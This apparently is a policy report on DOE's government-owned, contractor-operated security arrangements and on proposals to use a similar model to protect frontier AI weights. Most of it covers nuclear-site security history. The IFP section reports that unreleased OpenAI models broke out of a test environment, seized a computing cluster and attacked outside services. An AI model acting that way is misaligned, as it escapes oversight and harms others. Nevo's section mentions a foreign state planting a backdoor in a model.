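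Oak Ridge National Laboratory's contract gives the contractor, UT-Battelle, "overall responsibility for security posture at the site," including physical protection, computer security, personnel security and accounting for nuclear material. But the government makes several of the most important decisions.

DOE decides what kind of attack its sites must withstand. A classified policy called the Design Basis Threat describes the number of attackers, their weapons and their abilities. The operator analyzes the risks at its own site and plans defenses to match, but it can't choose to plan for a lesser threat. An AI developer, by contrast, can choose which of RAND's security levels to aim for.

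The operator and the government both vet staff. Under the security clause in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's contract, UT-Battelle first checks an applicant's education, references, credit and last three years of employment. It also checks local police records where the law allows, and tests for illegal drugs. Federal investigators then look into the applicant's background, and DOE decides whether to grant a clearance. The two main kinds are Q and L, with Q giving access to more sensitive material. UT-Battelle may hire someone before the clearance arrives, but that person can't see anything classified until then. The operator therefore chooses its own scientists, but DOE can deny them access to classified material.

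The sites differ most in who employs their armed guards, which DOE calls the protective force. At Oak Ridge, DOE has hired a security company directly, under a contract separate from UT-Battelle's. At Sandia the operator employs the guards, and at Los Alamos the operator uses a subcontractor. Federal law lets DOE authorize contractors' guards to carry firearms and make arrests, which gives them more authority than ordinary private guards.

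A separate guard company gives DOE a second source of information about a site, but it can also leave gaps in security. When intruders broke into Y-12 in 2012, the guards worked for one company while the plant's operator maintained the alarms and cameras. Afterward, the government put the guards under the operator so that one company would be responsible for the whole security system.

UT-Battelle must appoint a qualified counterintelligence officer, who briefs employees before they travel abroad or meet foreign nationals and debriefs them afterward. The officer immediately reports to DOE headquarters any sign that a foreign intelligence service is targeting the laboratory. The officer also assists the US intelligence agencies, which have sources that no laboratory could have.

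Only federal officials can make the original decision to classify a kind of information. The operator's trained employees apply those decisions to individual documents, and if the guidance doesn't cover something that looks sensitive, they refer it to a federal official. A frontier cluster would produce new findings every day, so reviewing them would be a lot of work, and the operator's staff would do much of it.

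DOE also monitors who owns the operator. UT-Battelle has to report changes in foreign ownership, control or influence, and DOE decides whether they pose an undue risk. If the operator can't or won't fix the problem, DOE can end the contract. An AI company with large foreign investors would have to address its foreign ownership before signing.

Responsibility for computer security is divided similarly. The operator builds and runs the systems and their protections, but a federal official must accept the remaining risk before a system goes into use. Everyone with access to information on a DOE computer agrees in writing to give up any expectation of privacy on it. They also agree to let investigators access any DOE computer they use, during their period of access and for three years afterward. Many AI researchers would be unused to these terms, but the terms would make it easier to catch an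 insider copying model weights.

### Who pays when secrets are lost

An operator that fails to protect classified information can lose some or all of its fee. The contract sorts failures into three degrees by the damage they do or could do. First-degree failures, the most serious, involve Top Secret information or some other highly restricted material, and include creating a serious risk of a leak even if nobody exploits it. DOE normally takes 26 to 100 percent of the year's earned fee for a first-degree failure, 11 to 25 percent for a second-degree failure, and up to 10 percent for a third-degree failure.

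DOE must consider how much control the operator had over the event, what the operator had done to prevent it, and whether the operator found the problem itself. Failing to report the loss of Top Secret information promptly is itself a first-degree failure. The operator therefore has good reason to report its own failures.

DOE can also fine an operator or its subcontractors under 10 CFR Part 824, a regulation that took effect in 2005. Congress authorized these fines in 1999, after a security scandal at Los Alamos, and set the maximum at $100,000 per violation. That maximum has since risen with inflation. In 2007 DOE proposed fines of $3 million for the University of California and $300,000 for the company that had replaced it as Los Alamos's operator, after a subcontractor's employee took classified material home. People who disclose secrets or fail to protect them can also face criminal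 charges.

These fines are small compared with the billions of dollars invested in a set of frontier weights. An operator probably worries more about losing a contract that can last for decades and about damage to its reputation. A company that made most of its money elsewhere would have less to fear from losing the contract.

### Who pays for a nuclear accident

The government gives its operators much stronger protection against accidents. The protection that DuPont first obtained now comes from the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Under the indemnity clause in Oak Ridge National Laboratory's contract, DOE pays the public's claims against the operator, UT-Battelle, after a nuclear accident, along with any legal costs DOE approves. UT-Battelle has to buy insurance against such claims only if DOE tells it to, and DOE then pays for the insurance. The indemnity applies even if UT-Battelle has broken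 the contract.

In 2005 Congress capped the protection at $10 billion for an accident in the United States and tied the cap to inflation. The published contract limits the protection to $500 million for an accident abroad, but Congress raised that limit to $2 billion in March 2024, when it extended the Price-Anderson Act to the end of 2065.

In exchange for this protection, the operator gives up some of its legal defenses. If DOE declares an accident an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence," UT-Battelle can't avoid liability by arguing that it wasn't negligent or that someone else was to blame. Victims therefore don't have to prove fault, and the government pays the damages. DOE can also take over the defense of any claim it may have to pay.

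The indemnity doesn't cover penalties for breaking safety rules. DOE can fine the operator, and employees who knowingly break the rules can face criminal penalties. Older versions of the clause exempted seven named operators from the fines, including AT&T and the University of California. In 2005, Congress replaced that exemption with a limit for nonprofits, whose fines in any year can't exceed the fees they receive that year.

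The Price-Anderson Act would not help an AI company whose model caused harm, because it applies only to nuclear accidents. The Oak Ridge contract has a second indemnity clause that might be a better precedent. It relies on a 1958 law, Public Law 85-804, which allows the government to protect defense contractors against "unusually hazardous" risks as well as nuclear ones. For AI, the government would have to define the hazard in the contract, and nobody has yet settled what an AI accident is or how large the damage could be.

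### The division of duties at Oak Ridge

| Duty | DOE | Operator (UT-Battelle) | Guard contractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property | Owns the site and equipment | Buys, maintains and keeps track of equipment | Looks after the equipment it uses |
| Work program | Sets goals and authorizes work | Proposes projects, hires staff and runs the research | None |
| Threat to defend against | Defines it | Analyzes local risks and plans the defenses | Trains to meet it |
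| Clearances | Grants or refuses them after a federal investigation | Screens applicants and tests them for drugs | Screens its own recruits |
| Armed protection | Sets standards and hires the guard company | Coordinates physical protection with the guards | Employs the guards and responds to intruders |
| Counterintelligence | Receives reports and works with intelligence agencies | Appoints an officer, briefs staff and reports suspicions | Reports suspicious activity |
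| Classification | Decides what kinds of information are secret | Applies those decisions to documents | Follows the rules for the secrets it handles |
| Computers | Accepts the risk before a system goes into use | Builds, runs and protects the systems | Protects the buildings that house them |
| Loss of secrets | Cuts fees and imposes fines | Can lose its whole fee for the year and pay fines | Can face penalties for its own failures |
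| Nuclear accident | Pays public claims up to the legal limit | Receives the indemnity but can face safety fines | Receives the indemnity if it is liable |

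## How well have contractor-run nuclear sites kept their secrets?

The Oak Ridge contract sets out each party's duties but doesn't guarantee that they are done well. The best public evidence about performance comes from official inquiries into security failures. Four groups of failures span most of the history of the contractor-run sites: wartime spying at Los Alamos, repeated lapses there between 1999 and 2006, the 2012 break-in at Y-12, and hackers' intrusions into DOE networks. Some happened partly because the government had split responsibility for security, while others could have happened under any owner.

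### The spies at Los Alamos

Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had become a British citizen, arrived at Los Alamos in August 1944 with a team of British scientists and stayed until June 1946. He had already worked in New York on the gas process that K-25 used to enrich uranium. *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report to Congress by the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, found that the project had withheld nothing about the Los Alamos weapons work from him. He gave Soviet agents detailed written data on the bomb and the enrichment process. The committee estimated that Fuchs and three others had advanced the Soviet program by at least 18 months.

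Fuchs never underwent an American background check. The Army accepted the British government's assurance that he was trustworthy. British officials had known since 1941 that German police reports named him as a Communist, but they had no way to check the claim. The Army could not easily have checked either, since Fuchs had grown up in an enemy country. It was also in a hurry, and much of its security effort went into keeping out German and Japanese agents.

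The FBI might have helped, but it had no responsibility for vetting the Manhattan Project's staff until 1947. Its director, J. Edgar Hoover, reportedly did not learn of the project until the spring of 1943, through his agents' surveillance of a Communist official in California. *Venona* (Benson and Warner 1996), a collection of documents on Soviet espionage, describes a security system that Soviet agents could easily penetrate but American counterintelligence agencies could not monitor.

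Responsibility for Fuchs was therefore divided between two governments and between two American agencies. The University of California, which operated the laboratory, did not decide whether to trust him. A laboratory staffed entirely by federal employees would have admitted him on the same British assurance.

Once inside, Fuchs had a reputation for following the security rules scrupulously, though he had approached Soviet intelligence himself as soon as he understood what he was working on. The Army and the FBI caught people passing information from the project's laboratories in Berkeley and Chicago, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*. But the historian Alex Wellerstein (2015) points out in *Why spy?* that the Army caught no spies at Los Alamos, despite tapping telephones and opening mail. The project's internal history, written in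 1944, stated confidently that no substantial information had leaked. The government did not declassify the page containing this mistaken judgment until 2014, according to Aftergood (2014) in *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*.

Theodore Hall escaped attention for longer. He joined the project at 18 and passed information to the Soviet Union while working as a junior physicist on the plutonium bomb. American codebreakers later identified him in Soviet intelligence cables. The FBI questioned him in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him, and the public learned about him only when the government released the decoded cables in 1995. The Joint Committee's 1951 report doesn't list him among the known spies, and it states that investigators knew of no successful atomic espionage against the United States after mid-1946. According to the Nuclear Museum, Hall also passed information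 about the hydrogen bomb after he moved from Los Alamos to the University of Chicago.

The public learned of a fourth spy 24 years after learning of Hall. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, used FBI files to identify Oscar Seborer, an Army engineer who had worked at Oak Ridge and then Los Alamos. An FBI informant had heard about him by 1955, but Seborer had left the United States in 1951 and was living in Moscow. Los Alamos National Laboratory still considers Fuchs by far the most damaging of the four.

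A credit check would probably not have revealed the spies' motives. Fuchs, a committed Communist, accepted small sums from his Soviet contacts, but the Joint Committee thought money had little to do with his spying. Hall said in 1997 that he had thought an American monopoly on nuclear weapons was dangerous.

Compartmentalization limited the damage elsewhere in the project. About 200,000 people worked on the bomb in the United States, Britain and Canada, and the Joint Committee estimated that only a few hundred knew enough to give the Soviet Union sweeping help. Many of them were at Los Alamos, because Groves had let its scientists discuss the whole design. Even David Greenglass, an Army machinist there who also spied, learned far more than his job required. The committee concluded that choosing trustworthy people mattered more than fences or document controls, noting that none of the serious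 damage came from break-ins at atomic sites.

### Los Alamos from 1999 to 2006

In May 1999 a House committee under Representative Christopher Cox reported that China had stolen classified information about seven American warheads, including the W88, which submarines carry on Trident II missiles. The Congressional Research Service's guide to the affair, *China*, describes how suspicions about the W88 led the FBI to investigate Wen Ho Lee, a Taiwan-born scientist at Los Alamos.

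The government never proved that Lee had given China anything. But investigators found that during the 1990s he had moved large amounts of weapons-simulation code from the laboratory's classified network to an unclassified one and copied it onto portable tapes. They never recovered several of the tapes, which Lee said he had destroyed. He spent nine months in jail awaiting trial, and in September 2000 he pleaded guilty to one charge of mishandling defense information. The judge apologized for how the government had treated him.

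President Clinton had meanwhile asked the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a panel of outside advisers, to review security at the weapons laboratories. The board (1999) interviewed more than 100 witnesses in three months and concluded that DOE had the worst record on secrecy its members had ever encountered. It was more impressed by physical security and found only a few cases in which an outsider had forced a way into a site. If anything, the guards had too many weapons, since an earlier audit had counted more than four for every armed officer at Los Alamos.

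The board found that DOE and the laboratories were much worse at protecting information. Federal background investigations could take years, and tens of thousands of people were waiting for one. Staff had periodically declared thousands of classified documents lost. Some counterintelligence officers worked part-time and had little experience. Visits to key weapons laboratories by people from countries that DOE considered sensitive had risen from about 500 a year in the late 1980s to more than 1,600 in the mid-1990s. The board observed that foreign agents probably could not enter by force, but they could apply for a pass and start a conversation. Nextgov's *Cybersecurity holes persist at DOE labs, study finds* (1999) reported the board's finding that the weapons laboratories' networks were still "riddled with vulnerabilities" after the spy scandal.

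Divided responsibility contributed a great deal to these problems. Until a reorganization in early 1999, Sandia answered to nine DOE security organizations. When the board asked senior DOE officials whom they reported to, they usually answered, "It depends." A 1998 government assessment found that DOE had no adequate way to reward or penalize an operator's daily security work, short of ending the contract. The later system of graded fee cuts and fines was partly a response to that gap.

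Much of the confusion was inside DOE, so replacing contractors with federal employees would not have been enough to remove it. The department had gone through nine secretaries in 22 years, and the board thought officials and laboratory managers had learned to wait out each reform. DOE had also cut security spending by roughly a third in a decade. In fiscal year 1997, it budgeted only $3.7 million for counterintelligence and spent $2.3 million.

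The board put even more weight on attitudes. It thought many scientists and managers saw security as an obstacle, and that no reorganization would protect secrets unless that changed. A private AI company could have the same trouble with researchers who know their subject much better than the people who write their security rules.

The board recommended moving the weapons work to a more independent agency, either inside DOE or separate from it. In September 1999, Congress chose to put the agency inside DOE, and the new agency, NNSA, began work on March 1, 2000. Contractors continued to run the laboratories.

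Within months, Los Alamos lost track of two computer hard drives containing nuclear secrets, which later turned up behind a photocopier. In Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000), the board's chairman complained that DOE had done little to follow the recommendations. NNSA was so new that the incident is weak evidence against the reform, but the lapses continued. In 2004 the laboratory halted most of its work to search for two missing classified disks. Investigators concluded that the disks had never existed and that staff had only created inventory labels for them. DOE still cut the university's fee for the year by about two-thirds.

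In October 2006, police investigating drugs at a trailer near Los Alamos found classified documents and a flash drive that a subcontractor's employee had taken home. She had copied files through a computer port that the laboratory should have disabled. The breach led to the fines that DOE proposed in 2007. A new company had replaced the University of California as the laboratory's operator in June 2006, so neither a new federal agency nor a new operator had fixed the basic weakness.

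Lee's tapes and the flash drive most closely resemble a theft of model weights, because in both cases someone with legitimate access moved files onto portable media. Confused lines of authority help explain why nobody had enforced stricter controls, but the technical weakness would have been just as dangerous in a private or federal data center.

### The break-in at Y-12

The Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge has a fortified building that stores most of the country's stockpile of highly enriched uranium, which can be used to make bombs. Y-12 planned to spend about $150 million on security in fiscal year 2012 and had a reputation as one of the safest sites in the country.

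Early on July 28, 2012, peace activists Michael Walli, Greg Boertje-Obed and Megan Rice, an 82-year-old nun, cut their way to that building. Prosecutors charged them with trespassing and damaging property, Oak Ridge Today (2012) reported. The DOE Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) reconstructs what went wrong that night.

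The activists cut through three fences around the building, and sensors set off several alarms. A fixed camera that should have covered the spot had been broken for about six months. An officer inside the building used a movable camera to check the alarm instead, which the rules did not allow. The camera showed the intruders, two of whom were already inside the security zone and cutting the next fence, but the officer missed them. Another officer silenced a local alarm without looking through the window or gun port.

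The activists then reached the building, painted on it and beat the wall with a hammer. Officers heard the hammering and assumed it came from maintenance workers, who sometimes arrived before dawn without notice. A single guard drove over about 20 minutes after the activists arrived, according to *Y-12 Drops the Ball on Security Upgrades*, an article by the watchdog group POGO. The guard told investigators he had not noticed the activists until they walked up to his vehicle and surrendered. He stayed in the vehicle to take a call from a supervisor and did not draw his weapon when he got out. The activists kept taking things out of their backpacks until the supervisor arrived and secured the scene.

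They never entered the building or reached any uranium. An armed group would have had to get through the walls and face the heavier response that followed. But attackers with explosives would have gained valuable time from the same mistakes.

The inspector general blamed part of the failure on separate contracts, with the operator maintaining the equipment and another company supplying the guards. Guards often learned that a device was broken only when they tried to use it. During an $85 million upgrade of the security system, the guard company raised many concerns and sometimes recommended a delay. The operator's project manager decided that many of these concerns could wait, and was unable to tell investigators how many had been resolved by the night of the break-in. The upgrade also took maintenance workers away from repairs.

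The two companies had miscommunicated before. In 2006 the inspector general found that the gun openings in 90 new concrete barriers at Y-12 were too small for the sights on the guards' weapons. The guard company had information that could have corrected the specification before construction, but it did not pass it on.

The split between DOE and its contractors did at least as much harm. Federal and contractor managers received a daily list of broken equipment, but neither group worked out the combined effect of the outages. Y-12 did not classify its cameras as critical, so repairs could wait. Federal officials said that under the contractor assurance system they could not press for repairs if the operator had identified the problem and arranged a substitute, such as sending a guard to look. One said superiors had told them not to evaluate how contractors did the work. The site's favorable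 security reports to headquarters relied on the contractors' self-assessments.

The equipment tests were unreliable too. Staff checked only whether a device was sending a signal, so nobody noticed that one of its features had stopped working. The inspector general thought that feature would probably have detected the intruders as soon as they entered the security zone.

After the break-in, one of the inspectors DOE sent to the site found a copy of the next day's test for guards in the patrol vehicle of the guard-company official escorting him, the DOE Office of Inspector General reported in a follow-up. DOE had to rewrite the test. It had asked contractors to help prepare the original because they knew the site, which gave them a chance to see the questions. The Inspector General's *Special Report* says the email distributing the test asked contractor staff for comments without giving detailed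 instructions on keeping it secret.

Other failures at Y-12 had little to do with contracts. Frequent false alarms may have made the guards complacent, and one officer failed to look out of a window, which a different employer would not have prevented. Budget pressure also played a part. After NNSA told the site to plan for less security money, the guard company ended nightly patrols of the interior and reduced other patrols. A company protecting its own building could easily have made the same cuts.

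Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles nuclear weapons, was also government-owned and contractor-run, but it classified its cameras as critical and needed federal approval before a guard could stand in for broken equipment. A GOCO arrangement can therefore include such rules. After the break-in at Y-12, NNSA demanded that the site's operator explain why it should keep its contract.

### Network intrusions

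Hackers have had more success than armed intruders at reaching DOE systems. In December 2020 the department found malicious code that Russian intelligence had hidden in an update to SolarWinds' network-management software. Thousands of companies and agencies had installed the same update. DOE said the code had reached only its business networks and had not affected NNSA's essential national security work.

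In July 2025, hackers exploited a previously unknown flaw in SharePoint, Microsoft's software for sharing documents. Microsoft linked some of the attacks to Chinese state groups. The flaw affected copies that organizations ran on their own servers, but not Microsoft's cloud version. DOE said the attacks began to affect the department, including NNSA, on July 18. It said the effect was minimal and very few systems were involved, because most of the department used the cloud version. Press reports at the time said the hackers were not known to have taken sensitive or classified information. In its statement, the department did not say whether they had copied other files, or whether federal offices or contractors ran the affected servers.

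Both intrusions began with flaws in commercial software that private companies also used, so government ownership neither caused nor prevented them. Divided responsibility could still have slowed the response if a contractor had to wait for federal instructions, but DOE's public statements contain no evidence that this happened.

DOE's main protection was to keep its most sensitive data elsewhere. The nuclear weapons systems run on classified networks with no internet connection. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cautions that such networks are still not immune to attack and that the unclassified research systems around them are more exposed. It argues that bringing in AI companies adds risk because an intruder can target the partner with the weakest security.

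Separation restricts an AI developer more than a weapons laboratory. Weapons designers can work for years without giving the public access to their files, but a developer that sells a model needs copies of the weights on machines that answer customers' requests, so it cannot keep every copy on an isolated network. Separation also depends on employees, and Lee defeated it by moving classified files to the open network himself.

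### What the public record leaves out

These cases probably understate the number of successful thefts, because copying a document leaves the original in place and is harder to notice than a broken fence. American authorities took more than three years to identify Fuchs after he left Los Alamos, and about nine years to hear of Seborer after he left. If similar delays apply today, some thefts from the 2010s and 2020s may still be unknown. The presidential board considered the evidence of Chinese spying serious but inconclusive, and thought the full damage might be impossible to establish.

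The record may also make DOE look worse than other organizations. Inspectors general, congressional committees and presidential boards can investigate its sites and publish what they find. A private company can investigate a leak quietly and may not have to disclose it publicly. Counting published failures would therefore favor companies that publish less. Spies also have many opportunities at the DOE weapons sites, which had more than 34,000 contractor employees by the late 1990s and hold secrets that foreign governments badly want.

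No private company has ever guarded a comparable collection of weapon designs and bomb fuel outside this system, so there is no direct test of how ownership affects security. The presidential board compared DOE with NASA and with DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency, both of which it thought had produced excellent science with respectable security. But neither ran a nuclear weapons laboratory, and NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory was also a government-owned site that a university operated. The comparison supports the board's criticism of DOE's management more than it supports a case against contractors.

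Federal employees steal secrets too. In 2016 Joshua Schulte, a programmer at the CIA, copied a large collection of the agency's hacking tools from an isolated network. The agency learned of the theft about a year later, when WikiLeaks began publishing material from the collection. The case involved no contract operator or divided contract, but it involved the same kind of undetected copying by a trusted employee.

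### Would model weights be more like uranium or a bomb design?

The sites have guarded nuclear material better than information, though not perfectly. Allan Nunn May, a British physicist spying for the Soviet Union, handed over laboratory samples of uranium in 1945. Another physicist, Sanford Simons, left Los Alamos with a little plutonium as a souvenir. The presidential board also found chronic problems in DOE's accounting for nuclear material. But known thefts from American weapons sites have involved small samples, while Fuchs gave away much of the bomb program's most valuable knowledge.

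| | Enriched uranium | Bomb design | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the owner has after a theft | Less uranium | The original design | The original weights |
| How a thief can take it away | In a container that radiation detectors may find | In documents or memory | On a storage drive or through a network |
| What the thief needs to know | How to handle it safely | Enough to recognize and explain the important parts | How to copy the files |
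| Whether the owner can recover it | Yes, if investigators find it in time | No, once someone has learned it | No, once someone has made another copy |

Weights are closer to a bomb design in the ways that led to the worst losses, but a weights thief would need less expertise than Fuchs had. Soviet agents had limited use for Greenglass because he could sketch parts of the bomb but could not supply the mathematics. An administrator who knew nothing about training AI could copy a model as completely as the scientist who designed it. A developer therefore has to worry about technicians and contractors as much as about its leading researchers.

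Unlike a bomb design, model weights are too large for anyone to memorize, so a cluster's exits are worth guarding roughly the way a uranium plant guards its doors. Limiting network speed works only if the owner also controls storage drives, since a pocket-sized drive can hold a whole model.

A cluster's owner would also have to test these controls by trying to get data out. Staff at Y-12 had confirmed that the device was sending a signal, which did not show whether it would detect an intruder.

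## Who has proposed this model for frontier AI, and in what form?

People who want the US government to help protect frontier AI rarely use the term GOCO. Some still describe the same arrangement, while others cite the national laboratories but propose something quite different. The plans differ most in how much the government would own, from nothing new to entire AI companies.

### Partnership with the laboratories

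The plan that leans most on DOE's history asks for the least new ownership. Daniel Poneman, in *Putting the [Department of] Energy into AI, and Vice Versa* (2024), wanted to extend to AI the contracting tradition that began with DuPont and Union Carbide. Poneman, the department's deputy secretary from 2009 to 2014, thought the laboratories could help private companies develop the technology. (He also recommended new nuclear reactors to power AI, and had recently run a company that enriches uranium.)

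Poneman argued that nearly 80 years of guarding nuclear secrets had made secrecy part of the contractors' culture. The presidential board's 1999 report makes this hard to accept, because it found that many laboratory scientists treated security as an obstacle. His other precedent, Idaho National Laboratory, is more useful. The laboratory helps several fiercely competing companies design new reactors. It signs strict confidentiality agreements and keeps the scientists working on each design in separate teams. AI developers would want at least these protections before sharing a site with their rivals.

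Poneman conceded that the comparison with the Manhattan Project soon fails, because private companies already have the AI expertise, inventions and money.

Gekker and colleagues want developers to have access to secure computing at DOE's laboratories or at data centers built to military specifications. They leave open who would own the chips. They base their idea of a good partnership on a RAND analysis of earlier partnerships between the US government and industry. In those, the two sides shared costs and risks, companies received protection for their intellectual property, and contracts often ran for more than twenty years. Most of these features are also present in DOE's arrangement with UT-Battelle, which operates Oak Ridge. But the partners RAND studied also set the rules together, whereas DOE can impose its terms on UT-Battelle when negotiations fail. Gekker and colleagues suggest that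 a joint board of officials and companies could oversee audits, so that neither side dominates.

The researchers also explain why the older examples may not transfer well. The government was usually the main developer of the technology and could build security in from the start, whereas frontier developers already have their own models, staff and habits. Specialists at the researchers' workshop ranked partnerships sixth in importance among dozens of possible projects, but partnerships fell out of the top ten once the researchers accounted for the effort involved and the work already under way.

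*A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration’s AI Agenda*, from the policy research group Federation of American Scientists (FAS), proposes using the laboratories' contract model for a federally funded research and development center under the Department of Commerce. Its staff would work on AI science, international standards, security risks and export controls. The center would advise on protecting frontier models but would not house them. FAS chose this form because it offers more scale and flexibility than a government office and makes recruiting easier. DOE gives the same reasons for using operators.

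### A secure site that the government owns

The closest proposal to a GOCO cluster is Sella Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025). Nevo, who co-wrote RAND's security levels, called for data centers that would be "government-owned but operated through public-private partnerships" like those at DOE's laboratories. Nevo did not use the term GOCO, but the division of ownership and operation is the same.

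The Pentagon, DOE and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of NIST that works with AI companies on testing and standards, would first study whether any existing government or commercial building could be converted and what legal powers the project needed. The Pentagon or DOE would then sponsor small pilot sites that could run models but not train them. Staff would learn the job there and test individual defenses. The pilots would also handle sensitive government work, and could take in a model in an emergency if its developer discovered after training that it needed far more protection.

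Full-scale sites would follow, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. Nevo proposes that the Pentagon provide physical security and the intelligence agencies provide counterintelligence, with AI developers, chipmakers and cloud companies taking part. The operator would then do less of the security work than UT-Battelle does at Oak Ridge.

Like Gekker and colleagues, Nevo justified public money by pointing to harms that a company would not feel itself. For example, a foreign state might plant a backdoor in a model and save it for a war, without hurting the developer's profits in peacetime.

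One objection is that such a site would slow research down. Nevo responds that the government should build the capacity first and decide later whether to require its use, pay for it or leave the choice to the companies, since having the option would slow nobody. This is a good answer for a pilot but a weaker one for a site costing tens of billions, because chips lose value quickly and a site without regular work would have trouble keeping a practiced staff. The expected timeline has also grown from the two to three years over which Nevo wanted the agencies to coordinate the work to at least five years in the agenda that Nevo later wrote with Gekker.

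In 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), the Washington think tank that published Nevo's plan, returned to the idea of an emergency shelter for model weights. Like the SL5 Task Force, IFP worried that someone could steal a model capable of AI research and use it to train better ones. It recommended that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies, CAISI and research centers such as RAND build a prototype cluster at SL4 or SL5. Developers could then move their most sensitive weights into it "if the situation demands it."

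The first version would only run models, on hardware donated by AI companies, chipmakers or cloud providers. RAND estimates that the smallest useful site would cost $37 million to $50 million. IFP left open who would operate the facility and referred readers to Nevo for the details, so the two proposals are not independent endorsements of the same idea.

IFP also saw the cluster as a way to contain models during testing, a reason with no parallel at Los Alamos or Y-12. In July 2026, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. A sealed government site could prevent such a breakout as well as theft.

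Moving a model's weights into the shelter can't undo an earlier theft, and the research behind the model stays at the company. The plan therefore works only if officials and developers recognize a dangerous model early and move it at once. Its strength is that the government could find out whether its security rules and a private operator's staff can work together, for a tiny fraction of the cost of a frontier cluster.

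### A national project

Other writers expect the government to take charge of frontier development itself. The best-known is Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), he predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the United States would have some form of government project to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. He expected a few hundred leading researchers to move to a secure location and the companies to merge their efforts more or less voluntarily. The period he named is only now beginning, and the leading developers are still private companies.

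Aschenbrenner wrote that this need not look like nationalization, although many readers took it that way. He suggested a joint venture between the government, the AI developers and the cloud companies, or a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin. Those two companies mostly supply the Pentagon, which is a looser tie than an operator has with DOE. He also expected the AI companies to return to civilian products once the most dangerous period had passed, as Boeing did when it drew on its bomber work to build the 707 airliner.

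Aschenbrenner's security argument relies heavily on one unnamed expert. By his account, the expert thought China could probably steal the weights even after a private crash program, if it made the theft its top priority, and that only something like a government project could cut the chance below 10 percent. No outsider can check that figure, and RAND's interviewees disagreed deeply about the same question. Aschenbrenner also noted that some private trading firms keep secrets that an employee could give away in an hour's conversation. But those firms mainly have to worry about competitors, not a foreign intelligence service with billions to spend.

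Aschenbrenner had a better reply to the complaint that security slows research. He argued that slowing research by a tenth for security could ruin a company if its rivals didn't do the same. If every American company accepted the same delay, the country would still keep most of its lead, whereas theft could wipe that lead out. The argument is sound if the delay is about a tenth, but he chose that number as an illustration. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Haydn Belfield (2024) thought the highest security levels would probably severely damage recruitment, retention and the pace of research.

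Aschenbrenner's second reason for wanting government involvement was that no chief executive should have sole command of a technology as powerful as a weapon. DOE's right to set a laboratory's goals and authorize its work would partly address this concern, which better security would not.

Harris and Harris (2025) came closer to the GOCO model in *America's Superintelligence Project*. The two brothers run Gladstone AI, a firm that advises on AI and national security, and spent a year interviewing more than 100 specialists about how a national project could work. They concluded that if a single department oversaw the project, it would probably have to be DOE, because of its experience with infrastructure, energy and security. One option was for DOE to sponsor a group of federally funded research and development centers that would supervise the project.

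But most of the energy, defense and security specialists Harris and Harris asked, including some inside the government, doubted that the government could run such a project day to day. Frontier AI moves too fast and needs quick commitments of people and money that agencies can't make. Harris and Harris therefore limited the government to supervising the project generally and closely monitoring its security, the control of its AI systems, and its chain of command. Private investors would keep funding the AI work in return for a share of the profits, while the government would pay for security and oversight. By contrast, an operator at a DOE laboratory puts in almost no money and earns a modest fee.

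The Harris brothers also argued that defenses alone would not be enough. The intelligence and special forces veterans they interviewed insisted that a project could survive only alongside an active campaign against foreign spies and rival AI programs. The government would have to run that campaign whoever owned the data center, because no laboratory operator could, and the brothers accepted that it could escalate.

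The report's evidence is uneven. Its claim that China has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier developer rests largely on anonymous interviews, and parts of the text are blacked out. The doubts about government management are more convincing, since some came from officials who had little reason to criticize their own agencies.

### Turning the companies into public agencies

Schneier and Sanders (2026) proposed the most public ownership in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, written in August, two months after both companies had filed to sell shares to the public. Bruce Schneier is a well-known security specialist, but he and Nathan Sanders made a mainly economic argument. They argued that new models lose their value within months and free competitors are close behind, so the companies may never make a lasting profit. If the companies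 fail, they wrote, the government should take them over and run them for the public's benefit.

Schneier and Sanders would split each AI company in two. The research and product side would become something like a national laboratory, and the data centers would become utilities, many of them locally or regionally owned. The new laboratories would be federal agencies paying civil-service salaries, whereas at most national laboratories, including Sandia and Oak Ridge, the scientists work for the contractor that operates the site. Schneier and Sanders also want the most important models to be open and transparent, which is nearly the opposite of what a secure cluster is for, since anyone could copy a model if the government published its weights.

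The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *National Security Case for AI* (2024) argued for publicly owned and operated computing, data and model development, together with utility-style regulation of private companies. It claimed that this would serve national security better than leaving the leading companies alone.

Lockwood (2024), in *A critique of the call for public AI*, replied that the cheap, mission-driven AI staff such plans rely on do not exist. Schneier and Sanders accept that some researchers would leave, but doubt that the remaining private companies could keep paying such high salaries after a crash. A crash would also lower the price of the companies, which is one of the main obstacles to public ownership. But their plan depends on a crash that had not happened when they wrote, and it does not address the models that exist now.

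| Proposal | What the government would own | Who would run it | Compared with GOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poneman | The laboratories it already has | Laboratory operators, working with companies | Uses existing GOCO sites |
| Gekker and colleagues | Undecided | Government and companies together | Could take this form |
| Nevo | New SL5 data centers | A public-private partnership | The same in all but name |
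| IFP | A prototype secure cluster | Undecided | Government-owned, with no operator chosen |
| Aschenbrenner | Unclear | A joint venture or defense contractors | Closer to a defense supplier |
| Harris and Harris | A national project, probably under DOE | Mostly private partners | Similar, but investors share the profits |
| Schneier and Sanders | The AI companies | Federal agencies and public utilities | Government-operated |

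### What Washington has taken up

Harris and Harris note that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project" for artificial general intelligence in its 2024 report.

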